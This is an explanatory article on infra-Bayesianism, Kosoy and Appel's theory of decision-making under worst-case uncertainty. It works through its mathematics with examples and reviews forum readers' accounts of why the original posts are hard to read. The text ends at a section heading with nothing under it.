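# Why infra-Bayesian papers are widely reported as hard to read

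## What infra-Bayesianism is and where it is written down

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions in a world too complicated for it to model exactly. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people want), developed it with Alex Appel, who posts online as Diffractor. They began publishing it in August 2020 as a series of long posts on the forum LessWrong. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning represents an agent's uncertainty as a single probability distribution. Infra-Bayesianism uses a set of distributions and ranks plans by how well they do under the worst member of the set. In a podcast interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy said the aim was to analyze learning algorithms when nobody can assume that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. The founding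 texts have a reputation for being hard to read, even among people with mathematical training.

### Probability and the missing hypothesis

A probability distribution can serve as a rule for computing expected values. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.3, a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't has an expected value of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0, or 0.3. The same distribution assigns a value of 1.3 to a ticket that pays 2 for rain and 1 for dry weather. In a 2021 interview, Kosoy suggested to Filan that distributions are just "gadgets for taking expected values", and much of the theory follows from changing the rule for computing those values.

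A Bayesian learner starts with several hypotheses, each a complete probability distribution over what might happen, and a prior, which gives every hypothesis a weight. After an observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. For example, suppose two hypotheses have equal weights, and the daily chance of rain is 0.2 under one and 0.6 under the other. If it rains, the products are 0.1 and 0.3, so the new weights are 0.25 and 0.75. The forecast chance of rain for the next day rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

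The best guarantees for this procedure depend on realizability, the assumption that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the true environment exactly. Brittany Gelb, in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, cites the merging of opinions theorem, which says that if the prior gives the true hypothesis any weight, a learner who keeps to one policy will eventually make predictions that match events. Without realizability, the result depends on the case. Gelb imagines a learner who watches a coin and assumes independent flips with some fixed, unknown bias. It estimates the chance of heads as the number of heads seen plus 1, divided by the number of flips seen plus 2. If the coin strictly alternates, the estimate settles at 1/2, which is wrong but tolerable. If the coin gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the estimate never settles. It is 2/3 just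 before the run of eight tails, and about 0.35 just before the run of sixteen heads that follows.

An agent that is part of its world cannot assume realizability, meaning that one of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. The agent has to compute with many hypotheses at once, so each must be simpler to compute than the agent itself. But the world contains the agent, and perhaps even more complex agents. Diffractor and Vanessa conclude in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that the realizable setting is usually only a toy model.

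A commenter under Gelb's post doubted that this follows. Suppose a learner must find out which of two functions someone is using to label networks of points. The first gives the size of the largest group of points that all connect to one another, and the second gives the size of the largest group with no connections between them. No known method computes either efficiently in general. But the learner can tell them apart with one query, because a network of n points with every connection present gets the label n from the first function and 1 from the second. So a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis that it could not run. Another participant agreed but called such cases contrived, and thought it extremely implausible that anyone could specify a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. This has not been proved, but it seems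 a safe assumption for an agent in the physical world.

A gap in a Bayesian learner's hypotheses about one part of its data can also harm its predictions about other parts. In the 2022 interview, Kosoy gives the example of a stream of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a pattern the learner has considered and the odd-numbered bits follow nothing it has considered. Every Bayesian hypothesis must assign probabilities to the odd bits as well, and errors there can stop the learner from finding the right account of the even ones.

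### Credal sets and the maximin rule

Infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to leave some things unspecified. Its basic tool for this is the credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that any mixture of two members is also a member, and "closed" means that the set includes its boundary. When there are only two possible outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities. Credal sets are older than infra-Bayesianism. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) credits the name to Levi and a general theory of such sets to Walley.

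Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.6. A ticket that pays 1 if it rains is then worth between 0.2 and 0.6, and the agent has no basis for picking a figure within that range. It uses the maximin rule, which selects the option with the highest worst-case expected value. Buying the ticket at a price p has a worst-case expected value of 0.2 − p. Selling it at p, which means owing 1 if it rains, has a worst-case expected value of p − 0.6. Doing nothing yields 0.

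| Price of the ticket | Worst case if the agent buys | Worst case if the agent sells | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.1 | −0.5 | Buy |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | Neither |
| 0.7 | −0.5 | +0.1 | Sell |

The agent buys at prices below 0.2, sells at prices above 0.6, and otherwise does not trade. A Bayesian who had settled on a probability of 0.4 would buy at 0.39 and sell at 0.41.

The original sequence uses the name Murphy for whatever picks the worst distribution. Because Murphy's choice depends on what the agent does (0.2 against a buyer, 0.6 against a seller), no single probability can replace the interval. Murphy need not be a real opponent. Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, treats the adversary mainly as a metaphor for features of the world that are difficult or impossible to model. The worst case is a lower bound on how well the agent can expect to do, and an agent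 whose surroundings are not hostile will usually do better.

Worst-case values do not add up the way ordinary expected values do. The rain ticket has a worst-case value of 0.2. A ticket paying 1 for dry weather has a worst-case value of 0.4, since the chance of a dry day lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Together the two tickets always pay 1, so the pair has a worst-case value of 1. This is more than the sum of the separate values, 0.6, because Murphy has to choose one distribution for both tickets, and making rain less likely makes dry weather more likely.

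Credal sets are the simplest case of the theory's general object, the infradistribution. *infra-Bayesianism*, an entry in the mathematics wiki nLab, describes infradistributions as generalizing credal sets in the same way that credal sets generalize probability distributions. Kosoy and Appel needed the extra generality for updating. They pair each scaled distribution with a number that records value from histories that did not occur, and this pair is called an a-measure.

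### A prior over sets, and regret

The agent treats several credal sets as rival hypotheses and uses a prior to give each a weight. To value a plan, it finds the plan's lowest expected value within each set, then averages those minima by weight. An agent that instead put all its uncertainty into one large set would be of little use, because if the set held every possible distribution, Murphy could make almost any plan come out as badly as any other.

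Instead of using a single rain interval, the agent can give equal weight to a dry-season hypothesis, under which the chance of rain lies between 0.2 and 0.3, and a wet-season hypothesis, under which it lies between 0.5 and 0.6. The worst-case value of the rain ticket is 0.2 in the dry season and 0.5 in the wet, which averages to 0.35. For a seller, the worst cases are 0.3 and 0.6, which average to 0.45. The agent therefore buys below 0.35 and sells above 0.45, a much narrower gap than before. Observations also shift the weights. After months with rain on more than half the days, hardly any weight remains on the dry season, so Murphy's choice is effectively limited to chances between 0.5 and 0.6, and the ticket's worst-case value approaches 0.5.

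*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of combining hypotheses. A classical mixture gives each hypothesis a weight. A Knightian mixture pools them without weights, and the agent plans for the worst case among them. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, whose term "Knightian uncertainty" refers to uncertainty that can't be reduced to probabilities. How cautious the agent is depends on which uncertainties its designer puts in each kind of mixture.

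Filan asked Kosoy why the agent should not average inside the sets too. Kosoy answered that any such average is a single distribution again, which brings back the Bayesian guarantee, and that guarantee covers only environments that match something in the prior. With a set, the environment only has to lie somewhere inside it. The theory therefore still assumes something like realizability, because at least one of the sets must contain the truth. Appel and Kosoy (2025) call this form of the assumption much weaker and more realistic in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. In Kosoy's example about city traffic, a hypothesis fixes the expected total of trips to the beach and the cinema, but not how drivers divide between them.

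Researchers show that an agent of this kind learns by proving a regret bound, a limit on how much it loses compared with the best policy for the true hypothesis. The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, or "arms", and sees only what that pick brings. In the version that Kosoy and Pathak define, every hypothesis assigns a credal set to each arm. On each round the learner picks an arm, an adversary picks a distribution from the arm's true credal set, and chance draws an outcome from that distribution. Let V* be the highest worst-case expected reward that any arm secures under the true hypothesis. Then, over T rounds,

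regret = T × V* − (the learner's expected total reward).

If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. Kosoy proved a bound for one class of these problems that grows roughly as the square root of T. Leaving constants aside, the average shortfall is then at most 0.1 per round after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.

This standard of comparison is weaker than the usual one in work on adversarial bandits, which compares the learner with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Kosoy presents the weaker standard as a tradeoff for assuming less about the world. Even so, low regret can secure more than a worst-case income. Appel and Kosoy point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that a learner with low regret against all of them must do about as well as the highest guarantee among the true ones. Suppose it rains each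 day with a constant probability of 0.55 and rain tickets always cost 0.3. The intervals from 0.2 to 0.6 and from 0.5 to 0.6 both contain the true probability. Under the first, the best guarantee is zero, from not trading, while the second guarantees a buyer 0.2 a day. A learner that has both among its hypotheses, and low regret against each, must eventually earn about 0.2 a day or more.

### The posts and the papers

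Most of the writing that gave infra-Bayesianism its reputation for being hard to read consists of forum posts, though readers often call them "papers". The index page of the original sequence, *Infra-Bayesianism*, lists 24 posts, 15 of which are proof sections. Two long technical posts, "Basic Inframeasure Theory" and "Belief Functions And Decision Theory", date from 27 August 2020, and more followed in 2021. According to the opening post, Kosoy came up with almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel typed everything up and fleshed out the proof sketches.

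In late 2021 the two published "Infra-Bayesian Physicalism: a Formal Theory of Naturalized Induction", an extension in which hypotheses are about the physical world and which computations it runs. It was also a forum post, with its proofs in separate posts.

Academic papers came later. When Filan interviewed Kosoy in 2021, a first paper, perhaps on bandits, was still only planned. The preprint of that work, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, went online on 9 May 2024, and the journal version followed in July 2025. People who complained in 2021 or 2022 that infra-Bayesian "papers" were difficult were therefore talking about posts.

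Gelb's introductory sequence, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, also consists of forum posts. Its second part appeared on 17 May 2025 and its third on 22 August 2025. A note at the top of the original sequence now directs newcomers to it. The academic papers continued in 2026 with a workshop paper by Aryal and colleagues and an October paper by Kosoy and Pathak.

| Work | Authors | Date | Kind | Length |
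|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original sequence | Kosoy and Appel | From August 2020 | Forum posts | 24 posts, 15 of them proofs |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Kosoy and Appel | Late 2021 | Forum post | One long post, plus proofs |
| *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* | Kosoy | July 2025 | Paper, *Journal of Machine Learning Research* | 75 pages |
| *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* | Appel and Kosoy | Mid-2025 | Paper, Conference on Learning Theory | 83 pages |
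| *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* | Gelb | From 2025 | Forum posts | Five parts, plus proofs |

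## What readers have said about the difficulty

Most of the evidence that infra-Bayesian writing is hard to read comes from people who tried to read it and described the experience on LessWrong or its companion site for alignment research, the Alignment Forum. The fullest discussion is in the comments on a job advertisement. These people range from casual readers to a trained mathematician who spent more than three months on the subject.

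### A search for someone to explain the theory

*Job Offering: Help Communicate Infrabayesianism* was a March 2022 post by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, who was looking for someone to make the theory easier to learn. He thought the theory was very promising, mainly because it could limit how badly an agent's decisions turn out, while earlier theories had mostly limited errors of prediction. But he had talked with several people who had "bounced off" the write-ups, meaning they started reading and gave up, and he was tempted to call this a near-universal experience.

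Demski worked carefully through the first three posts and went back to his notes more than once, but he still couldn't apply the ideas with confidence in his own work. The forum's topic page, *Infra-Bayesianism*, gives reading times of 14, 29 and 39 minutes for those posts, or 82 minutes in total, but learning the material evidently takes longer.

Candidates for the advertised job had to be able to understand the mathematics fully, judge how best to explain it, and edit well. The work would probably include writing new explanations from the ground up, helping with a textbook and exercises, and editing further posts. Someone later asked whether the advertisement had led to a hire who then produced something, and was told that it had.

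The advertisement drew 22 comments, and three of the commenters had given up on the written material at some point. One of them, who had a background in mathematics and had once been excited about rigorous mathematical work on alignment, wrote that it was hard to tell whether the theory was worth the time without already knowing what it was about. Here the difficulty of the text is hard to separate from doubt about its value, because readers have to understand a fair amount before they can judge whether learning more would be worthwhile.

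A second commenter had "read" (the commenter's quotation marks) the first four posts before giving up. They then opened a later post, "The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs", hoping for a summary, but it was enormous and not a summary. They looked for recorded lectures and found none, and only then realized that the sequence was original research, explained for perhaps the first time, and not an account of an established theory. They still couldn't explain what an inframeasure is (roughly, an infradistribution before rescaling), and guessed that it might be a Bayesian model of many Bayesian agents. That guess adds another layer of averaging to ordinary Bayesian reasoning but leaves out the worst-case rule.

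Another participant explained infradistributions and their purpose better, but admitted to forgetting why one can't just update every distribution in a set, which is the argument for the theory's most complicated part. One of the theory's authors replied that updating each distribution separately breaks dynamic consistency, so an agent that updates and then acts may depart from the plan that looked best beforehand.

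The third commenter had given up on everything they tried before Filan's first podcast interview with Kosoy. Someone else called one paragraph of that interview especially enlightening.

Others in the thread were less familiar with the theory. One said they were somewhat confused by it but sensed that it was important, and offered to test an article for lay readers. Another asked whether the beta and gamma families count as infradistributions, since each is a set of distributions with adjustable settings. A beta distribution over a coin's unknown bias weights each possible bias, which gives a single average chance of heads, whereas a credal set has no weights. The commenter may not have read any of the sequence, but the question shows how easily a newcomer can mistake the theory's starting point for something familiar.

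The most specific request came from a commenter who wanted a clean, self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages that gave the main insights, even if it lost some generality and left some things informal. The commenter found the existing material either very informal, like the opening post and the podcast, or so technical that it seemed to require reading a lot of dull material before the interesting parts. With logical induction, an earlier theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, the commenter said a reader could get the main idea from a short version of the paper or from a talk. An FAQ or a piece consisting only of examples might also help. The commenter had not read any of the technical parts, so the request is good evidence of what puts off prospective readers but weaker evidence of what the posts are like to work through.

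The complaint also spread beyond the forum. A day after the advertisement appeared, Morgan Rogers (2022) shared it in *Infrabayesianism*, a message on a discussion server for category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. Rogers wrote that AI safety had a few very advanced mathematical frameworks that only a small number of people could currently get into, and thought category theorists might be able to spot flaws in the abstractions. But Rogers had not yet learned the theory and was passing on news of the job, so the message doesn't count as another reader's experience.

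### Five weeks without a comment

Demski also pointed to an earlier post, *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks* (4 January 2022), in which Evan R. Murphy asked whether people had overlooked the long write-up of infra-Bayesian physicalism. Kosoy had told a weekly call of alignment researchers that she wanted feedback on the write-up. Murphy found that it had received no comments in about five weeks, although it proposed a formal solution to a problem that had been open for years.

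Murphy offered several possible explanations. People may have been busy over the holidays, or they may have forgotten about the post once it left the front page. The post also came with proofs and complex-looking mathematics, which take time to digest and which only some of the forum's readers can follow.

One commenter wanted to look into the post but put it off because of the "dense, novel math notation", then forgot about it. The commenter also had a new baby and a paper to revise. A comment from someone else summarizing what they had got out of the post would have helped.

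The lack of response is only weak evidence that the physicalism post was unusually hard. Murphy looked through about 200 posts and found others that had also drawn no comments or links from other people on the Alignment Forum, even though they contained original research, were more than two weeks old, and had at least 20 points from readers' votes. The physicalism post did, moreover, get a response eventually. *Infra-Bayesianism* later listed it with 24 comments and a score of 115.

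### Readers who kept going

Readers who persisted are more useful sources than those who stopped early, because they can say which parts remained unclear. In May 2022, one such reader, a blogger who posts as Jan, tried to explain the theory's update rule in *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* using pictures and school mathematics.

Jan imagines looking for a phone in a dark room, with two prior guesses about where it is. A red light blinks that fits one guess better than the other. The update rule includes a function g, which Jan describes as how much the agent cares about outcomes that the evidence has made unlikely. In the theory, g supplies the value from histories that did not occur. If g is 0 everywhere, the rule works much like Bayes' rule applied to each guess separately, and the guess that fits the light poorly shrinks. If g is 1 everywhere, that guess can grow instead. Jan concludes that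 this is a very cautious way to reason, and worries that noise could badly disrupt the updates.

So Jan could work with the rule and simulate its effects. But Kosoy and Appel explain the reason for having g in three parts, and Jan did not understand even the first, "Despite having read it at least twice!" Demski had almost the opposite problem. He could explain why the theory mattered, but he wasn't fluent enough to use it.

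David Matolcsi had better conditions for learning infra-Bayesianism than almost any other reader. He had a background in pure mathematics and spent about three and a half months on a fellowship at SERI MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. Kosoy mentored him and answered his questions throughout. In February 2023, near the end of the fellowship, Matolcsi wrote that he had not come close to understanding infra-Bayesianism in real detail. He had also come to doubt its usefulness. He advised anyone who still wanted to work on it to wait for a more readable version, which Kosoy had told him was in preparation, before reading the original posts.

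Matolcsi also reported that, according to Kosoy, only three people in the world fully understood the sequence, but did not explain what Kosoy counted as full understanding. One commenter asked who the third person was, besides Kosoy and Appel. Another suggested Matolcsi, who had already said he was not at that level.

That remark may depend heavily on the word "fully", since a reader could follow the definitions and use the main theorems without having mastered every proof. *Infra-Bayesianism* lists four posts by Matolcsi, including a long comparison of performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism, and an argument that the theory leads to an objectionable restriction on what an agent can value. He could criticize the theory in technical terms while saying that he did not understand it in detail. The figure of three is therefore a poor guide to how many people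 can use infra-Bayesianism.

### What the authors have conceded

In their opening post, Diffractor and Vanessa warned that the sequence had the "math textbook issue", meaning that its new concepts build on one another, so nobody could read it in a single sitting. They invited readers to join a group reading on a chat server, where they would answer questions. They also thanked Alex Mennen, whose comments on drafts had made the text much more comprehensible.

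In LessWrong's annual review, members reassess older posts. During the review of posts from 2020, a commenter called the sequence a favorite among that year's work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it is to be an agent, but did so "without actually understanding it". The commenter still gave a reasonable outline of the central idea, which suggests that they understood the motivation but not the technical development. They wrote that the sequence was tricky and that other people would have to help the community digest it. Another person, looking for course material, asked whether there was a more polished write-up.

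One of the authors replied that the best resource would be a set of exercises from which readers could reinvent much of the theory, and that solving them would teach more than "slogging through the old posts". But the exercises varied unpredictably in difficulty, and the author had received little feedback because people had to work through all of them to give it. In the same discussion, the author wrote that much of the material on inframeasures could now be explained better from scratch, and described plans for a "living textbook" that would change as the theory did.

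In a note that must date from 2025 or later, Diffractor and Vanessa say that the sequence uses "obsolete notation" and that they did not optimize it for teaching. They now direct newcomers to Gelb's introduction, but still value the sequence for some results that appear nowhere else.

The authors' note about obsolete notation in the sequence carries more weight than a complaint from someone who gave up after a few pages, because they know the material and have no obvious motive to criticize their own work. But the concession is limited. Notation can become obsolete because its inventors found something better or because the theory changed, and neither means that it was unreadable in 2020. They also do not say that the mathematics could have been easier. Still, the obsolete notation makes the material harder for newcomers today, since symbols they learn from the sequence may not match those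 in later work.

### Counting the complaints

The table below counts comments in three discussions: the one under Demski's advertisement, the one under Murphy's post, and the annual-review discussion of the first post. It leaves out comments by Demski, Murphy and the theory's authors. Sorting the comments takes some judgment, and a comment can appear in more than one row. For instance, one commenter said a series of posts is hard to improve bit by bit and proposed a wiki, hoping it would produce a better introduction. The table counts that comment as both a complaint about the format and a request for an easier introduction.

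| Complaint or request | Advertisement | Murphy's post | Annual review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants an easier or shorter way in | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Gave up or put off reading | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Confused about the theory as a whole | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Too much to read before the point | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Wants examples or worked problems | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Value or relevance unclear | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
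| Notation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Format of a series of posts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lacks the necessary mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Readers mostly asked for a remedy without saying what made the papers hard to read. A request to "write something shorter" could be a response to hard mathematics, bad notation or poor organization. The few comments that do name a cause point to several different ones, and there are far too few comments to rank them.

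The zero in the last row is surprising given the theory's reputation, but it doesn't show that the mathematics is easy. The advertisement was for someone who could master topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis, and a reader who knew none of these had little reason to join in. Elsewhere on the forum, a commenter who knew some linear algebra but no measure theory said they understood neither the original sequence nor a later rewriting because they lacked the prerequisites. People may also be more willing to tell an author that a text needs examples than to say that they lack the training for it.

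### Readers who got through

There seems to be no survey of people who started the sequence, and no comparison with how similar readers fare with other mathematics of the same length. The closest is the remark about logical induction, from someone who had not read the technical posts. Demski's advertisement also began from the claim that people were starting the sequence and giving up, which gave others with the same experience a reason to say so. Readers who were comfortable with the posts had less reason to comment, and might have applied for the job instead. The accounts also overlap. Demski cited Murphy's post, Rogers passed on Demski's advertisement, and some of the people Demski had talked to may also have commented.

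The forum's own figures offer a rough check that doesn't depend on anyone's description of their experience. These are the scores and comment counts that *Infra-Bayesianism* gives for the opening post and five technical posts that followed:

| Post | Date | Score | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence" | August 2020 | 111 | 62 |
| "Basic Inframeasure Theory" | August 2020 | 41 | 20 |
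| "Belief Functions And Decision Theory" | August 2020 | 22 | 7 |
| "Less Basic Inframeasure Theory" | December 2020 | 22 | 1 |
| "Inframeasures and Domain Theory" | March 2021 | 29 | 3 |
| "The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs" | April 2021 | 30 | 6 |

The drop in comments after the opening post could mean that many readers stopped there. But comment counts don't measure readership, and these include the authors' replies. An introduction also attracts general questions that nobody would raise under a post of theorems, so comments would probably decline somewhat even if everyone kept reading. Demski's advertisement scored 130, higher than any post in the table. The forum's members evidently wanted someone to explain the theory, whether or not they had tried to read it.

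Some readers did engage with the ideas. In the discussion under the opening post by Diffractor and Vanessa, one reader described an agent learning to play slot machines in a world where a meteor might crash through the ceiling at any moment, and asked whether worst-case reasoning would make the agent think only about the meteor. One of the two answered that it would not, provided the meteor belonged to a separate hypothesis with a small weight. Suppose the ordinary hypothesis has a weight of 0.95 and guarantees 0.6 from one machine and 0.4 from another, while the meteor hypothesis has a weight of 0.05 and gives 0 whatever the agent does. The machines are then worth 0.57 and 0.38, so the agent still prefers the better one.

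The questioner objected that some actions, such as tearful goodbyes, would keep their value even if the meteor struck. The author agreed that an agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about the meteor would spend a lot of time on goodbyes. If the meteor had only a small weight, though, the agent would change its behavior only when doing so sacrificed very little in the ordinary case, as with a call to its parents. Nobody in this exchange complained that the theory was impenetrable, but the questions mostly concern the opening post, which is much less technical than what follows.

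Better evidence comes from people who later wrote about the theory. *Infra-Bayesianism* lists an explanation by adamShimi from January 2021, less than five months after the sequence began. In December 2022 Pablo Villalobos compared infradistributions with causal abstractions, which are simplified models of cause and effect. In February 2024 Yegreg wrote a long post interpreting quantum mechanics within infra-Bayesian physicalism, and that May hannagabor wrote about infra-Bayesian bargaining. These posts show that people other than Kosoy and Appel could learn enough to work with the theory, though not that any of them found the original sequence easy.

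Some of these writers may have had help that an ordinary reader lacks. An earlier post by Yegreg came out of a research sprint at SERI MATS, the program through which Matolcsi worked with Kosoy. No one knows how many people have learned the theory from the posts alone.

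## The case that the mathematics itself is hard

The simplest explanation for the complaints is that the mathematics of infra-Bayesianism is hard, which limits how much better writing could have helped. adamShimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, came close to this view. He called the posts very dense and hard to understand fully, though he thought Kosoy and Appel were very good at giving intuitions for their ideas. He attributed the difficulty to "the sheer complexity of the theory" and to links with earlier research that the posts left implicit or mentioned only quickly. Extra references could have supplied those links, but the theory would have been just as complex.

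Even after the two authors had answered all of his questions, adamShimi wasn't sure that he understood every proof and result. His guide follows only one path through the material, yet he suggested setting aside between two hours and a whole afternoon to read it in detail. The authors' warning about the "math textbook issue" also suggests that the mathematics is hard.

The theory must also meet three requirements at once, which Diffractor and Vanessa set out in their opening post. An agent that updates on what it sees must still agree with its original plan. Hypotheses that can never lead to different results must count as the same hypothesis. And the theory must handle environments that respond to the agent's whole policy, such as one containing a predictor that has worked out in advance what the agent will do.

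Each requirement adds mathematical machinery. Suppose a set contains two environments, one that always produces outcome 0 and one that always produces outcome 1. Adding a third, which produces 0 after action 0 and 1 after action 1, gives Murphy no new way to do harm, because whatever the agent does, the third environment behaves like one of the first two. The sets with and without it therefore represent the same hypothesis. Infra-Bayesianism removes such duplicates by replacing sets of environments with "belief functions", which assign to each policy the range of results it could lead to.

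To model a predictor, infra-Bayesianism uses a separate copy of the environment for every policy that the predictor might expect. If the agent acts against the prediction built into a copy, it receives a huge or infinite reward, called Nirvana. Murphy picks the copy that is worst for the agent, and so never picks one with a wrong prediction. The agent can then reason as if the environment were responding to its policy, although no single copy does.

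The a-measure, the theory's least familiar basic object, comes from the requirement that an agent keep to its plan. The opening post introduces it with an example small enough to work through by hand.

### The coin example

An agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments, COPY or REVERSE HEADS, and assigns no probabilities to them. In COPY, the reward is 1 if the agent's answer matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, the reward is 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says, but if the coin lands heads, the reward is 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

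A deterministic policy fixes one answer for each side of the coin, so there are four of them. These are their expected rewards before the flip:

| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite of the coin | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Under the maximin rule, the agent should always say "tails".

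The agent here is restricted to deterministic policies. If it could randomize, it would do better by always saying "tails" on tails and saying "tails" three times out of four on heads, which yields 0.625 in both environments. Diffractor and Vanessa exclude randomized policies partly because such policies require a source of random bits that the rest of the world can neither read nor influence. An agent in their theory can still consult a random number generator, but the generator is part of the environment and may be biased or insecure. The infinite-reward version of Nirvana also fails when policies are random.

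Suppose the coin lands heads. The obvious way to update is to condition each environment on heads separately and stay uncertain between them. Saying "heads" is then worth 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. If it says "heads", its policy is to match the coin, which guaranteed only half as much as the plan.

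One reader of the opening post proposed a small change that sharpens the conflict, in which REVERSE HEADS gives a reward of 0.1 instead of 0 for saying "heads" when the coin lands heads. Before the flip, always saying "tails" still guarantees 0.5, and matching the coin now guarantees 0.3. But once the coin lands heads, separate updating gives "heads" a worst case of 0.1 and "tails" a worst case of 0, so the agent is no longer indifferent and will abandon its best plan every time it sees heads.

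Dynamic consistency rules this out. If two policies differ only in what they do after a certain history, and one looks better once the agent has updated on that history, it must also have looked better at the start.

Infra-Bayesianism achieves this by keeping two numbers that separate updating throws away. One is the scale, which is the probability that the environment gave to what the agent saw. Here it is 0.5 in both environments. The other is b, the expected reward from the branch that did not occur. The agent planned to say "tails" on tails, which would have earned 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. That branch had a probability of 0.5, so b is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. The value of an answer is the scale times its reward, plus b:

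| Answer on heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |

These are the same values that the two policies had before the flip, so the agent sticks to its plan.

Aryal and colleagues give the general step as a formula:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

Here μ is a probability distribution over histories and λ is its scale. L equals 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for all others, and g is the reward each complete history would bring. The formula restricts the distribution to the histories still possible and adds the expected reward of the others to b. For COPY, λ starts at 1 and b at 0, and the amount added is 0.5 × 1.

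The scale doesn't affect the choice in the coin example because both environments gave heads the same probability. In another example from the opening post, one distribution gives the observation a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.01. Updating them separately ignores that the first predicted the observation 50 times better. But keeping the scales without b doesn't help, because multiplying by 0.01 gives almost every choice a very low expected utility under the distribution that predicted badly, and the worst-case rule then depends only on that distribution.

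For example, suppose option X would now bring 0.8 under the good predictor and 0.3 under the bad one, while option Y would bring 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose also that the agent would have expected 0.5 under either distribution if it had seen something else. The worst-case values are then:

| Method | Option X | Option Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update separately | 0.3 | 0.4 | Y |
| Keep the scales only | 0.003 | 0.006 | Y |
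| Keep the scales and b | 0.498 | 0.45 | X |

Only the last method agrees with what the agent would have planned.

The final step in the coin example is normalizing so that a certain reward of 0 is worth 0 and a certain reward of 1 is worth 1. After heads, the agent is sure of at least 0.25 from b whatever it does, and a certain reward of 1 would raise its guarantee to 0.75. Subtracting 0.25 and doubling gives both environments a scale of 1, with b equal to 0.5 for COPY and 0 for REVERSE HEADS. "Tails" is now worth 0.5 and "heads" is worth 0.

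The agent started with an ordinary set of environments, but after a single coin flip, no credal set (a set of probability distributions) can produce these values. With a credal set, halving every reward halves the worst-case value. Here, if the rewards for answers on heads are halved, "tails" is worth 0 + 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 + 0 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is still 0.5.

### Why the other branch matters

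The arithmetic so far is simple, but it has an odd consequence. Suppose the agent had planned, unwisely, to say "heads" if the coin landed tails. The tails branch would then have paid 0 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, so b would be 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. When the coin lands heads, saying "tails" is worth 0 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "heads" is worth 0.5 and 0.25. The worst cases are 0 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads", so the agent should now say "heads". The coin result and the payments are the same as before, but the agent's best answer has changed because of what it would have said on tails.

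This cannot happen to a Bayesian. If a Bayesian agent gives COPY a probability of p, then on heads the answer "heads" is worth p and "tails" is worth 1 − p, whatever it planned to answer on tails. The tails branch adds the same amount to the value of both answers, so it cancels out when the agent compares them. Under the maximin rule, the tails branch matters because it adds different amounts in different environments and so affects which environment is worst.

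A reader trained in ordinary probability has to stop ignoring what did not happen. This seems to be a conceptual difficulty that clearer prose could explain but not remove. It also fits Jan's experience, since Jan could simulate the update rule without understanding why it contained the function g.

The reader who proposed the 0.1 payment questioned whether the agent should give up that habit, suggesting that the agent that has seen heads might be right and its earlier self wrong. One of the theory's authors replied that people could ask the same of Bayes' rule, since nothing forces anyone to respect their earlier beliefs. The author argued for consistency because regret bounds measure performance from the starting point, so an algorithm designed to meet them should stay consistent with that point. This is a good reason for someone who wants to prove theorems about learning, but it is less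 compelling as an account of how a person ought to think.

### Whether a simpler rule would do

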